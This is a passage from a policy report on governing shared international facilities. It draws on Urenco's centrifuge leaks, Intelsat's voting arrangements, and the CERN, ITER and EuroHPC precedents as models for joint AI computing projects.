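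In 1972, Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco. He had only a limited security clearance, but he visited the Almelo plant, and in late 1974 he spent about two weeks there translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. A colleague, Frits Veerman, noticed centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors, who did not act. FDO moved Khan to other work in 1975. He left for Pakistan that December and did not return.

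Khan took designs for a Dutch centrifuge and a better German one, along with knowledge of the firms that supplied the parts. Knowing the suppliers may have been almost as useful as having the drawings, because Pakistan could then order components it could not make. Pakistan based its first two types of centrifuge on these designs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran and Libya.

The basic failure was that nobody limited Khan's access to what his clearance allowed. A rule like the one in the Treaty of Cardiff, which requires every government's consent before an outsider sees confidential material, would have helped only if someone had applied it at a subcontractor. The failure to act on warnings is harder to explain. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the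 agency could watch him. If that is true, better vetting would have solved only part of the problem. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned.

Iraq got help with its centrifuge programme from Germans who had had legitimate access to the technology. Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse had worked on centrifuges at MAN, a Munich engineering group that made them for Urenco. From 1988 they advised Iraqi engineers and provided drawings of an early design. Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had also worked at MAN, brought documents on a more advanced machine and sold Iraq carbon-fibre rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside a centrifuge. Iraq had got no further than testing single machines when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991. A German court convicted Schaab of treason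 in 1999.

A nationality rule would not have stopped any of the three men. There was no safeguard to keep people from leaving with classified papers they had worked on, or to detect when former specialists took paid work abroad. Export controls should also have caught the rotors, but no control could have erased what the men remembered.

### Did sharing cause the leaks?

Wider membership seems to have made Khan's theft more damaging but not to have caused it. The Netherlands had its own centrifuge programme before Urenco existed, and a careless Dutch subcontractor could have lost the Dutch design without any treaty. But Khan could also read the German design in the Netherlands because the partners were comparing each other's machines, whereas a purely Dutch programme would have had only one design to lose.

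The partnership contributed less to the Iraqi case. German engineers at a German firm sold what they knew, and a national German programme would have needed much the same people. Cooperation may have improved the later design that Schaab sold, but it did not give him access to that design.

The modern centrifuge is the best example of an earlier failure of national secrecy. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, helped develop it in the Soviet Union after 1945. The Soviet authorities released him in 1956 without papers, and he rebuilt the machine from memory in the United States. His work became a starting point for the centrifuge programmes in Western Europe.

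Black-box supply keeps designs from customers, but designers, manufacturers and subcontractors still need them. It would not have prevented either theft from Urenco, because Khan and the Germans worked for firms that developed or made the machines. ETC has gathered this work under one owner, which makes it easier to supervise. The Treaty of Cardiff also obliges a government to tell its partners promptly about a suspected leak and to report what it has done to prevent another. But the state where the leak occurs still decides whether to prosecute, as the Netherlands did in 1975.

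No theft of designs from Eunice or Georges Besse II is publicly known. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the United States and France already had nuclear weapons and so had little reason to steal centrifuge designs. China, which also had nuclear weapons, has built its own centrifuges since it received Russian ones. It had worked on the technology for decades before then, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it learned anything from the Russian machines.

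### If the host takes the plant

A black box gives much less protection against seizure by the host state. The operator's local staff already know how to run the plant, and the centrifuges can keep running after their maker leaves. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a Urenco plant dating from 1982 kept its oldest machines until 2016. The plant was still in use after its auxiliary systems were upgraded in 2024.

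ETC could refuse to send replacement centrifuges, but the effect would be slow. If one centrifuge in a hundred failed each year (an invented figure), a plant would still have about 90 per cent of them after ten years. Trouble would probably come sooner from failed valves, pumps or control systems, or from damage in a serious accident, which the supplier's engineers would normally help to repair. A host that wanted the plant to fuel its power reactors might find it unreliable within a few years.

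A host that wanted a bomb would need far less from the plant. One hundredth of Almelo's capacity could, in principle, do the enrichment work for about nine bombs a year. The host would have to change how the centrifuges are connected to reach weapons grade, and not knowing the plant's design would make that slower and riskier. But it could lose most of the centrifuges while it learned and still have enough. Neither treaty gives the supplier a right to disable the machines in such an emergency.

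The host could also open the centrifuges. Once ETC's staff and the other governments' inspectors had left, the covers would no longer protect the design, and the host would have thousands of machines to take apart. It would still have to work out how to make the rotors and bearings, which it could not fully learn from the finished parts. Even so, Iraq thought a few rotors and some drawings were worth buying, and a host that had seized a plant would have complete working machines.

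## How did Intelsat share control with a dominant member?

Intelsat's members were far less equal than Urenco's three governments, which joined with comparable technology and took equal votes. In 1964 the United States had a long lead in communications satellites and could have built and launched a global system alone, but it chose a shared one. For the first eight years it could pass routine decisions with its own votes but needed a few allies for major ones. In 1973 it accepted new terms that gave it less control.

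### Why the United States wanted partners

The American motives were largely political, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends Intelsat as a pattern for joint AI projects. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first man into space in April 1961, and President Kennedy wanted a contest that the United States could win soon. Communications satellites suited him because American engineers were already ahead. Washington also hoped to bring satellite links to developing countries before anyone else did, to draw them away from communism and their former colonial rulers.

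The likely alternative was a private monopoly. AT&T, which handled nearly all international calls from the United States, told the regulator in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. It favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer places. Satellites in synchronous orbit keep pace with the Earth's rotation and work with simpler ground stations. Those stations suited developing countries and also the American armed forces, which wanted portable ones.

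The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build the system. The Defense Department had argued for private ownership because it thought legislation would take too long, while the State Department wanted public ownership so that it could handle the diplomacy. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half of COMSAT's shares and the general public held the other half. Each group had six seats on the board, and the President appointed three more directors. According to its anniversary booklet, *COMSAT at 15* (COMSAT, 1978), the Act required COMSAT to set up a global commercial system in cooperation with organisations abroad.

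The United States could build the satellites alone, but international calls also needed ground stations abroad, which other governments could refuse to allow. Each of those governments also had an equal vote in the international body that allots radio frequencies. American negotiators therefore needed some foreign consent whatever they did, though far less than they ended up seeking.

The negotiators kept the talks small and outside the United Nations, where the Soviet Union could have delayed them and members would probably have favoured one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc and considered threatening to build a rival system, but concluded that they lacked the technology. The United States insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan to counterbalance them. The first agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after the US Communications Satellite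 Act. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system reached every inhabited continent, in time to carry pictures of the moon landing.

### The votes of 1964

Intelsat was set up by two agreements, one among governments and a Special Agreement among the telecommunications bodies they named. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains both, and an annex lists nineteen founding countries with a quota for each. A member's quota determined how much it paid and how many votes it had on the governing committee. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American figure.

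The annex lists COMSAT, which held the American quota, at 61.0 per cent, while Forethought gives 60.1. The founders had to give up votes proportionally as others joined, but the newcomers' original quotas could not total more than 17 per cent, so the founders kept at least 83 per cent of the votes. Eighty-three per cent of 61.0 is 50.6, which is consistent with Forethought's statement that the American share could never fall below 50.5. Starting from 60.1, the share could have fallen to 49.9, below a majority. The 60.1 is probably an error, perhaps from swapping two digits.

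The United States held 61 of the 100 votes, so it could pass any ordinary decision by itself at a valid meeting. A meeting was valid only if the other members present held at least 8.5 votes between them.

Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the main budget headings, the charges to users, large contracts, launches and the quotas of new members, needed a larger majority. The votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member, the United States, by at least 12.5, which meant a total of 73.5. The other eighteen countries had only 39 votes between them, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States. To block an American proposal, they had to withhold more than 26.5 of their votes.

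The fifteen European members, counting the Vatican, had 30.5 votes, enough to block a decision together. They lost this power if members with four or more votes between them defected. Italy had 2.2 votes, so it could defect alone without changing the outcome. Britain had 8.4 votes and France and West Germany had 6.1 each, so any one of them could break the bloc if Canada, Australia and Japan also supported the Americans.

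For some decisions, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes after a proposal had been before the committee for sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so with their support the United States could pass a proposal that all of Europe opposed. If any of the three sided with Europe, Europe could still block it. Britain's 8.4 votes were just short of the lower requirement, so the United States always needed at least two allies.

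| Allies voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough at first (12.5)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

The lower requirement covered less than Forethought's summary suggests. It applied to budgets, contracts and launches for the programme's first two phases, which were the experimental satellites of 1965 and basic global coverage, planned for late 1967. It also applied to the choice of satellite for the second phase. This gave the United States a way past a European block on the early decisions it cared about most. The Europeans could still indefinitely block decisions on later generations of satellites, and on charges or new members' quotas in any phase.

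As membership grew, the Europeans lost more influence, because their share of the votes shrank while the 12.5 threshold stayed fixed. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, the United States could reach the threshold with their votes and those of Canada, Australia and Japan, without any European support. If the newcomers had reached their 17 per cent ceiling, their votes alone would have been enough. COMSAT (1970) counted 76 member countries that summer, most of them very small investors. Yugoslavia, a communist state outside the Soviet bloc, had joined in February with a quota of 0.10 per cent, according to COMSAT.

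It is hard to tell how much difference these thresholds made in practice. The committee had to seek unanimity before voting, and Forethought reports that it usually succeeded. But members who know how a vote would go may settle beforehand, so a lack of contested votes doesn't prove that the thresholds had no effect.

### COMSAT as manager

COMSAT cast the American votes on the committee and, as manager, also carried out the committee's decisions. The other members could vote down a proposal, but COMSAT drafted most of the proposals. It prepared the yearly programme and budget, recommended which satellites to build, ran the design studies and operated the system.

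COMSAT, the American member, also did most of the buying. It normally chose the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name, but it needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. That rule covered the satellites, one of which cost $7.5 million in 1970, but left many studies and smaller purchases to COMSAT. Contracts signed before August 1964 stayed in force, so COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, when the partners joined.

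An outside member had few ways to check COMSAT's technical advice. COMSAT had to give the committee's representatives the information they needed, and members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, but the committee could appoint those technicians only with COMSAT's agreement. In 1970 John A. Johnson, a COMSAT vice-president, became chairman of the committee, which supervised COMSAT.

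COMSAT's role as manager also affected the risk of seizure by a host state. A satellite in orbit has no host state in the ordinary sense, but someone on the ground has to steer it, and during the interim period that was COMSAT, a company under American law. In a serious dispute, the American government would have had little need to seize anything because it could have tried to give COMSAT orders. The 1964 agreements gave the partners no staff of their own who could have taken over the controls.

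### What members received

Each member paid its quota of the construction cost, which was estimated at $200 million. Japan, with a 2 per cent quota, owed about $4 million, and COMSAT owed about $122 million. COMSAT could afford this because its first sale of shares had raised $200 million.

In exchange, members got capacity on the satellites and a return on their investment. Users paid a charge per unit, which was meant to cover running costs, the gradual repayment of capital and a return on it. The committee credited the repayment and return to members according to their quotas. A member that had 2 per cent of the investment but made 1 per cent of the calls would therefore pay 1 per cent of the charges and receive 2 per cent of the repayment and return. Members whose share of use was larger than their share of the investment thus paid those whose share of use was smaller.

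Contracts went to the best bid. The committee and COMSAT had to spread the work in rough proportion to quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, so a country with a weak space industry could pay its full share and win very little work.

Under the Special Agreement, members could see what contractors developed with Intelsat's money and use it without royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's own system. They could also get knowledge a contractor already owned, on fair terms, but only if they needed it to use the Intelsat-funded work. These rights excluded everything about rockets. They were therefore narrower than the free access to all inventions, technical data and information that Forethought describes. A European firm could learn to supply parts for the next Intelsat satellite, but it got no free licence to build a competing satellite and no help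 launching one.

A member's rights lapsed if it was three months late with a capital payment, and the committee could then treat it as having withdrawn. Ground stations needed the committee's approval to use the satellites. The agreements gave no one a general power to cut off a paying member for political reasons. They provided for an arbitration tribunal to hear legal disputes.

### Interim terms first, definitive terms later

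The 1964 agreements were explicitly temporary. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and the parties were to aim for new terms by January 1970. The parties promised that the new terms would be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all parties some part in setting general policy, but they did not promise any particular share of the votes.

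Forethought interprets the 1964 interim agreement as a trade. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted poor terms in exchange for another negotiation later, when they expected to be stronger. The Americans tried to make the interim period as long as they could because they wanted control while the important early decisions were being made. The most important was the choice of orbit, and the Americans got the synchronous satellites they wanted.

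The interim terms also favoured delay because they had no expiry date and stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. They left much about the changeover open. COMSAT's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a draft by the company's lawyers dated the day before the conference opened, pointed out that the 1964 texts did not settle when the new terms would count as in force or what would happen to members that declined to continue.

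The conference met in three sessions between February 1969 and May 1971, and a compromise drafted by Japan and Australia helped the talks progress. The new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. It needed approval from two-thirds of the member states, which together had to hold two-thirds of the quotas. The United States still held more than half of the quotas, so it could have kept the old terms in force by refusing to sign.

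The other members could not have forced this concession on the United States by vote. It signed because the old terms were worth less than before and refusing could have driven partners away. The system already covered the world and used the orbit that the United States had chosen. Any member could leave on three months' notice, and the partners ran the ground stations at their end of every call. Refusing would also have broken a public promise, in a project that the United States had started largely to win goodwill. None of the treaty texts shows how American officials weighed these points, so this explanation is partly inference.

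### The 1973 terms

Until 1973 the members owned the satellites jointly in undivided shares. INTELSAT, now an international organisation, then took over those shares and the existing contracts under the Operating Agreement that accompanied the new treaty.

The Intelsat treaty (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) created an Assembly of Parties for the governments and a Meeting of Signatories for the telecommunications bodies. These two bodies set general rules and policy. Each member had one vote, and decisions on matters of substance needed a two-thirds majority. Forethought's table lists weighted votes in the Meeting of Signatories, which contradicts Article VIII of the treaty. A Board of Governors controlled satellites, contracts and budgets. It had about twenty members, plus up to five more for regional groups of small investors.

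Votes on the board were still proportional to investment, which was proportional to use of the system. But no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the others. The cap did not limit investment, so if the United States accounted for half of the traffic, it would finance half of the investment but cast 40 per cent of the votes.

A substantive decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three governors, whatever their votes. At the 40 per cent cap, the United States needed at least three other governors with about 26.7 per cent of the votes to pass a proposal by the first route. The other governors held only 60 per cent, so they could not use that route without the United States. Its large vote was still a strong obstacle, but no longer an absolute veto,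 because they could use the second route. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule the United States and two allies, so it needed a third ally to be sure of blocking a proposal.

COMSAT gradually lost the management of Intelsat. It received a six-year management contract that ran until February 1979. At first, a Secretary General handled accounts and other administration, but could only observe COMSAT's major contract negotiations and had no authority over the company. A Director General, appointed by the board and confirmed by the Assembly, had to take office by the end of 1976, and from then on COMSAT answered to that official. The Director General still had to contract out technical work as far as practicable, so COMSAT could keep selling its services, though it no longer had the right to run the organisation.

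### Could members build rival systems?

The governments that signed the 1964 interim agreements wrote in the preamble that they wanted a single global system. No article forbids a member to build its own, although Forethought says that the agreements disallowed regional systems. Western countries' dependence on American rockets better explains the lack of competitors. France and West Germany, for example, had no working launcher for Symphonie, their pair of experimental communications satellites. The United States launched the satellites in 1974 and 1975 on condition that the two countries did not use them commercially. The episode strengthened the European case for developing the Ariane rocket.

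At the conference the United States wanted to keep the principle of a single system. The preamble of the INTELSAT (1971) agreement repeats the phrase, but Article XIV sets out how members could establish separate satellite systems. A member planning one for domestic public services had to consult the board on technical compatibility. For international public services it had to consult the Assembly, which also considered whether the new system would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". The Assembly had six months to respond and could only make recommendations. A member that ignored them might have faced a claim that it had breached its general duty to further the treaty's aims, and two-thirds of the Assembly could expel a member for a breach. Systems built solely for national security were exempt from this procedure.

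Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite traffic for more than a decade. Its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, founded in 1971, stayed small. Domestic systems began to take business from Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat did so in the 1980s. The United States, Intelsat's largest member, opened the market further in 1984, when President Reagan declared that separate international systems were in the American national interest. This allowed private American companies to compete with an organisation their own government had founded.

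Fibre-optic cables took most of the remaining telephone traffic in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same type of service, so when cables forced prices down on busy routes between rich countries, it also had to cut prices for poor countries, where it had little competition. Forethought thinks Intelsat lost the support of its richer members because of this and the end of the Cold War. They privatised it in 2001.

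## Which voting rules stop a member from acting alone?

A state joining a consortium needs to know whether any member can pass or block a decision alone, and whether the other members can outvote the state on something it cannot do without. A winning coalition is any group of members with enough votes to pass a decision. A blocking minority is any group whose refusal leaves the rest with too few votes to pass one.

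Urenco's Joint Committee decides by unanimity, so every member must agree. One vote per state counts every member equally. Weighted voting, which Intelsat used, gives more voting power to members that invest more or use the system more. A double majority requires both a share of the weighted votes and a minimum number of members.

### Five states, four rules

Suppose five states share a plant. A pays 52 per cent of the cost, B 20, C 12, D 10 and E 6. If each state has one vote, three of the five must agree. Under weighted voting, each state's share of the votes matches its share of the cost, and a decision requires more than half of the votes. A double majority requires more than half of the weighted votes and the agreement of at least three states.

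| Rule | Smallest winning coalitions | Smallest blocking minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All five | Any one state |
| One vote per state | Any three | Any three |
| Weighted voting | A alone | A alone |
| Double majority | A and any two others | A alone, or any three of the others |

If A proposes to stop supplying E, E can veto the proposal under unanimity. With one vote per state, or with a double majority, A needs two of B, C and D to vote with it. Under weighted voting, A decides alone.

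The other four members cannot raise A's charges under unanimity, or under either weighted rule, where they have only 48 votes. They can if each state has one vote, and C, D and E could then do it by themselves, although together they pay only 28 per cent of the cost.

Five states can form 31 different groups, counting single states. One vote per state and weighted voting each allow sixteen of those groups to pass a decision, so by that measure decisions are equally easy to pass under both rules. Under weighted voting, however, the sixteen are all the groups that include A, so the other four states have no influence.

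If the weighted threshold were raised to two-thirds, A would need the support of either B or two of the smaller states to pass a decision. A could still block any decision, as it could under the double majority. Removing that veto requires a cap on A's votes, like the 40 per cent cap that Intelsat adopted in 1973. If A's twelve surplus votes were divided equally among the other members, B, C and D would together have 51 votes and could pass a decision against A under the double majority.

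### CERN

Each CERN member state has one vote, however much it pays. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN's governing Council normally decides by a simple majority of the states present and voting. More than half of the members entitled to vote must attend. With 24 members, as in late 2024, at least thirteen would have to attend, and if only thirteen did, seven could pass a routine decision.

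The budget needs two-thirds of the states present and voting. Many larger decisions need two-thirds of *all* members, or 16 of 24, so staying away has the same effect as voting against. This rule covers new research programmes and changes to existing ones, the appointment and dismissal of a director-general, the scale of contributions, the financial rules and the removal of a member. If the decision directly concerns a programme, two-thirds of the states taking part in that programme must also agree.

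A single state can veto only a few decisions. All members must agree to admit a new one, and all must accept an amendment to the Convention in writing. A state that takes part in a programme can also stop the Council from changing certain financial commitments. For instance, once the Council has capped the share of a programme's cost that any member must pay, it cannot change the cap if a participant votes against the change.

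States outside a CERN programme do not pay for it and normally have no vote on how it runs. A government that dislikes a new accelerator can therefore stay out instead of trying to stop it, as long as it takes part in at least one of CERN's basic programmes.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which acts for the European countries. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out ITER's rules.

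The ITER Council must be unanimous on a dozen kinds of decision, including the choice of director-general, the staff regulations, the total budget for each phase, changes to how members divide the cost, loans, new members and policy on weapons proliferation. On everything else, the members must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote, with votes weighted to reflect their contributions.

The voting weights and the required majority are set in the Council's Rules of Procedure rather than in the agreement. The Council must adopt these rules unanimously, so no member could have had a weight imposed on it. The Council approves annual budgets within the agreed total by weighted vote. A member can therefore refuse to pay for an overrun but cannot automatically stop the year's work.

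The Council needs a member's consent to change which components that member supplies. It also needs the agreement of Euratom, the "Host Party", for decisions about safety, licensing and the environment, whatever the result of the vote.

### EuroHPC

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body that buys supercomputers. Its members are the EU, represented by the European Commission, and participating states, which include all 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland. Two industry associations are also members but have no vote.

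The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* (2020), defined a EuroHPC supercomputer as one that EuroHPC owns outright or jointly. A local organisation, the hosting entity, operates the machine under a contract. EuroHPC chooses the host and sets the conditions for using the EU's share of computing time. It can later transfer the machine to the host, sell it or shut it down.

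Under the statutes that the European Union adopted in 2021, the board must first seek consensus. If it has to vote, the Commission casts half of all the votes as a single block and the states share the other half. The majority depends on the subject:

- Administration, including the choice of director and the removal of members, needs the Commission and at least half of the states, which have equal votes.
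- Plans for buying machines and the choice of hosts need the Commission and at least 55 per cent of the participating EU countries, with at least 65 per cent of those countries' population.
- Tenders for a particular machine, and its later transfer, sale or closure, need 75 per cent of all votes. The states' half is divided according to what each contributed to that machine.
- Research plans need the Commission and 55 per cent of all participating states, and then a second vote under the population rule.

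Every decision needs the votes of the Commission and at least one state. The 75 per cent rule can make one state almost as powerful as the Commission. Suppose three states provided 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the national money for a machine. They would have 30, 15 and 5 votes, and the Commission would have 50. The Commission and the largest contributor could sell the machine with their 80 votes. The largest contributor could also block a sale, because the Commission and the two smaller contributors would have only 70 votes.

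In January 2026 the European Union extended this system to "AI gigafactories", large computing sites that private consortia will build and run with public support. Each was expected to have more than 100,000 advanced AI chips and cost €3–5 billion, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note prepared for ministers.

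The EU can pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match what it pays. If the equipment cost €3 billion, the EU would pay at most €510 million, and if the states matched that, the consortium would pay just under €2 billion. EuroHPC then owns the EU-funded part of the equipment for at least five years. The EU and the states get computing time in proportion to what they paid. The EU can instead commit to buying computing time and own none of the equipment.

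The consortium manages the site, but a body representing the Commission and the contributing states must approve a few decisions in advance. These include a change in who ultimately controls the site, the removal of critical assets from the EU, a significant change of purpose, and access for outside companies that might raise security concerns. The public owners can therefore veto some of the ways they could lose the site, but they have no veto over its daily operation.

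### The precedents compared

| Body | Main rule | Can one member carry a decision alone? | Can one member block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco's Joint Committee | Unanimity | No | Yes, any member |
| ETC's Quadripartite Committee | Unanimity | No | Yes, any member |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Votes by quota, with a higher threshold for major decisions | The United States, on routine matters | The United States |
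| Intelsat's board, 1973 | Weighted votes capped at 40 per cent, plus a minimum number of governors; or all but three governors | No | No, on a full board |
| CERN Council | One vote per state, with simple and two-thirds majorities | No | Only on a few listed matters |
| ITER Council | Unanimity on major matters, weighted votes on the rest | Not on major matters; otherwise the weights decide | Any member on major matters; Euratom on safety |
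| EuroHPC board | Half of the votes for the EU, half for the states | No | The EU always; a state that paid most of the national share, on some decisions about that machine |

None of these bodies clearly lets one member pass decisions by itself, except Intelsat in its first nine years. Vetoes are much more common. States that pay for a facility seem more willing to accept delays than orders from another state.

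### What votes do not reach

All these rules apply only to joint decisions, so they can't stop a member from doing a good deal of harm on its own. In the invented example, D has only 10 of the 100 votes, but if it hosts the plant, its police can close the road to it. If B makes the spare parts, it can delay a shipment even if the other members vote against it.

ITER's members supply much of the reactor as finished components, so one late delivery can hold up assembly. The ITER agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, also exempts members from transferring equipment or technology when their own export controls forbid it. A government could therefore tighten its controls and lawfully withhold a part without the ITER Council's approval. France, which hosts the reactor, has a similar power because the organisation must obey French licensing laws.

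CERN's members likewise keep their own rules on who may enter their territory, so winning a vote on a research programme does not give the scientists visas.

Control of the operator matters for the same reason. COMSAT drafted Intelsat's plans and ran its satellites, which gave the United States influence beyond its quota. To prevent such influence, the CERN and ITER treaties forbid staff to take instructions from any government. That should help with routine work, but it would help less if a government threatened an employee's family or future career at home.

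Unanimity can protect a member that acts alone, because an order to stop also needs every vote, including that member's own, as at Urenco. Unanimity prevents unilateral use only if the use requires permission or if the suspected member has no vote on the response.

### The deadlock objection

The usual objection to unanimity is that it makes agreement too hard, and harder still as membership grows. Suppose each member has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the rest. Three members would all accept it 73 per cent of the time, seven members 48 per cent, and 24 members only 8 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, the 24 members would almost always pass it.

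Real governments bargain and change proposals, so these figures overstate the problem. But bargaining also lets a member that cares little about a proposal demand something in return for its vote. At a facility that has to replace its equipment every few years, a long delay in reaching agreement could amount to a refusal.

One way to handle deadlock is to set time limits. Intelsat lowered the voting threshold for some early decisions after 60 days, and Urenco's members may pursue new research themselves if the joint enterprise has not accepted it after four months. ITER's limits are weaker. A member in a dispute can request mediation, which must begin within 30 days and end within another 60, but the mediation produces only a recommendation.

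Members can also agree in advance on what happens if they deadlock. ITER's agreement lasts 35 years and then expires unless the Council unanimously extends it. CERN can appoint an acting director if it has not filled the post. Such defaults keep a deadlock from paralysing the facility, but they favour whoever prefers the default. For example, an ITER member that wants to close the reactor on schedule only has to refuse an extension.

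A court or arbitrator can decide whether a member has broken a rule, but has little basis for deciding whether the partners should build a second plant. Disputes over CERN's Convention go to the International Court of Justice if the Council cannot settle them and the states have not agreed on another method. The Court of Justice of the European Union has jurisdiction over the contracts for AI gigafactories. ITER's members go to arbitration only if they agree to it when a dispute arises.

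None of these replies removes the conflict between protecting each member and getting decisions made. Requiring unanimity for only a few decisions probably does more to reduce it. CERN reserves unanimity mainly for changes to its membership and its Convention, and lets reluctant states stay out of new programmes. Opting out is harder at a plant with a single product, where a member that stays out of an expansion usually loses part of its share.

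### Removing a member

CERN's Council can expel a state for failing to fulfil its obligations under the Convention if two-thirds of all members vote to do so. A state loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, unless two-thirds of the members accept that it could not help falling behind.

EuroHPC's board can also remove a member that breaks its obligations, but only with the Commission's vote, so the states can't use this power against the EU.

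CERN cut off Russia, a major partner, without using its clause for removing members. Russia was an observer, not a member, and worked with CERN under a five-year cooperation agreement. Russia had no vote on the decision, and the Council did not have to show that Russia had breached the Convention.

CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2022 it agreed to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus, according to *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted When Europe Lab CERN Cuts Russia* (2024), an AFP report in The Moscow Times. The Council held the final vote on 15 December 2023, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024).

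The timing mattered because such agreements renew automatically for another five years unless one side gives at least six months' written notice (CERN, 2023). The agreement with Belarus expired on 27 June 2024, so CERN had to give notice by late December 2023. If the Council had not decided at that meeting, it would have had less than two weeks to stop the agreement from being extended to 2029. The Russian agreement ended on 30 November 2024, almost three years after the invasion.

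Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the invasion. AFP reported that the final break would affect around 500. Because the rule applied to employers, not nationality, about 90 people who found posts at European or American institutions could stay. Others had to leave because their visas depended on their link with CERN.

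The break also hurt the remaining partners, who had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and 50 million francs' worth of equipment that Russia had promised for upgrades. Teams spent much of the period before the break transferring the Russian groups' tasks and know-how to others, which an immediate expulsion in 2022 would have prevented. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research, thought they had mostly succeeded.

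The break was also incomplete, because the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, has sixteen member countries and its own agreement with CERN. In June 2022 the Council considered how it would decide whether to renew that agreement. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) shows that the Council needed only a simple majority to settle the procedure. That choice could affect how many members it took to end the cooperation. Nine could end it if renewal needed two-thirds of the 24 members, but it would take thirteen if ending it needed a majority of all members.

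CERN's Council extended cooperation with the institute in June 2024. A CERN spokesman told Swissinfo that the institute was an international organisation similar to CERN. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate, objected that Russia dominated it. According to Physics Today, nearly 80 per cent of the institute's budget and 93 per cent of its employees come from Russia. CERN allows existing work with the institute to continue but has barred new joint projects.

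If Russia had been a full member of CERN, the Council could have expelled it only with sixteen votes and only if Russia had breached the Convention. The Convention obliges members to pay their contributions and respect the independence of the staff, but it does not mention wars between states. Russia could have disputed its expulsion before the International Court of Justice. Expelling Russia from ITER, where it is a founding member, would have been even harder, because the ITER agreement has no article on expulsion and the partners could add one only with Russia's consent.

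## What protects a shared facility from its host state?

The usual legal protection for a shared facility is inviolability, which bars host authorities from entering or searching premises, or seizing property there, without consent. A consortium's voting rules alone do not stop the host state from sending in police. A host grants inviolability in a headquarters agreement, a treaty with an international organisation on its legal status in the host state. CERN has one such agreement with Switzerland and one with France, and neither country has ever tried to take the laboratory. But Israel and the Houthi movement in Yemen have both seized premises covered by the same kind of rule.

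### CERN's two hosts

After the Second World War, no single European country could pay for particle accelerators to match those of the United States and the Soviet Union. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint effort in a message to a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. Eleven states set up a provisional council in February 1952, and twelve signed CERN's Convention on 1 July 1953. The Convention could not take effect until Switzerland, the host state, had ratified it.

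CERN's first site covered 40 hectares at Meyrin, near Geneva, on the French border. *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (Taittinger, 1972), a report to the French Senate, describes how it grew. France leased CERN another 40 hectares for a token rent in 1965. In 1971 it promised 411 more for a larger accelerator about 40 metres underground, and CERN asked Switzerland for 70. Today's main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, runs through a 27-kilometre circular tunnel that crosses the border.

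The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955) sets out the basic terms of CERN's protection in Switzerland. No Swiss official may enter CERN's land or buildings without the express consent of its Director-General. CERN's property is immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference by a public authority, wherever it is and whoever holds it, so a court can't seize a magnet to pay a creditor. CERN's archives are inviolable, and nobody may censor its official communications.

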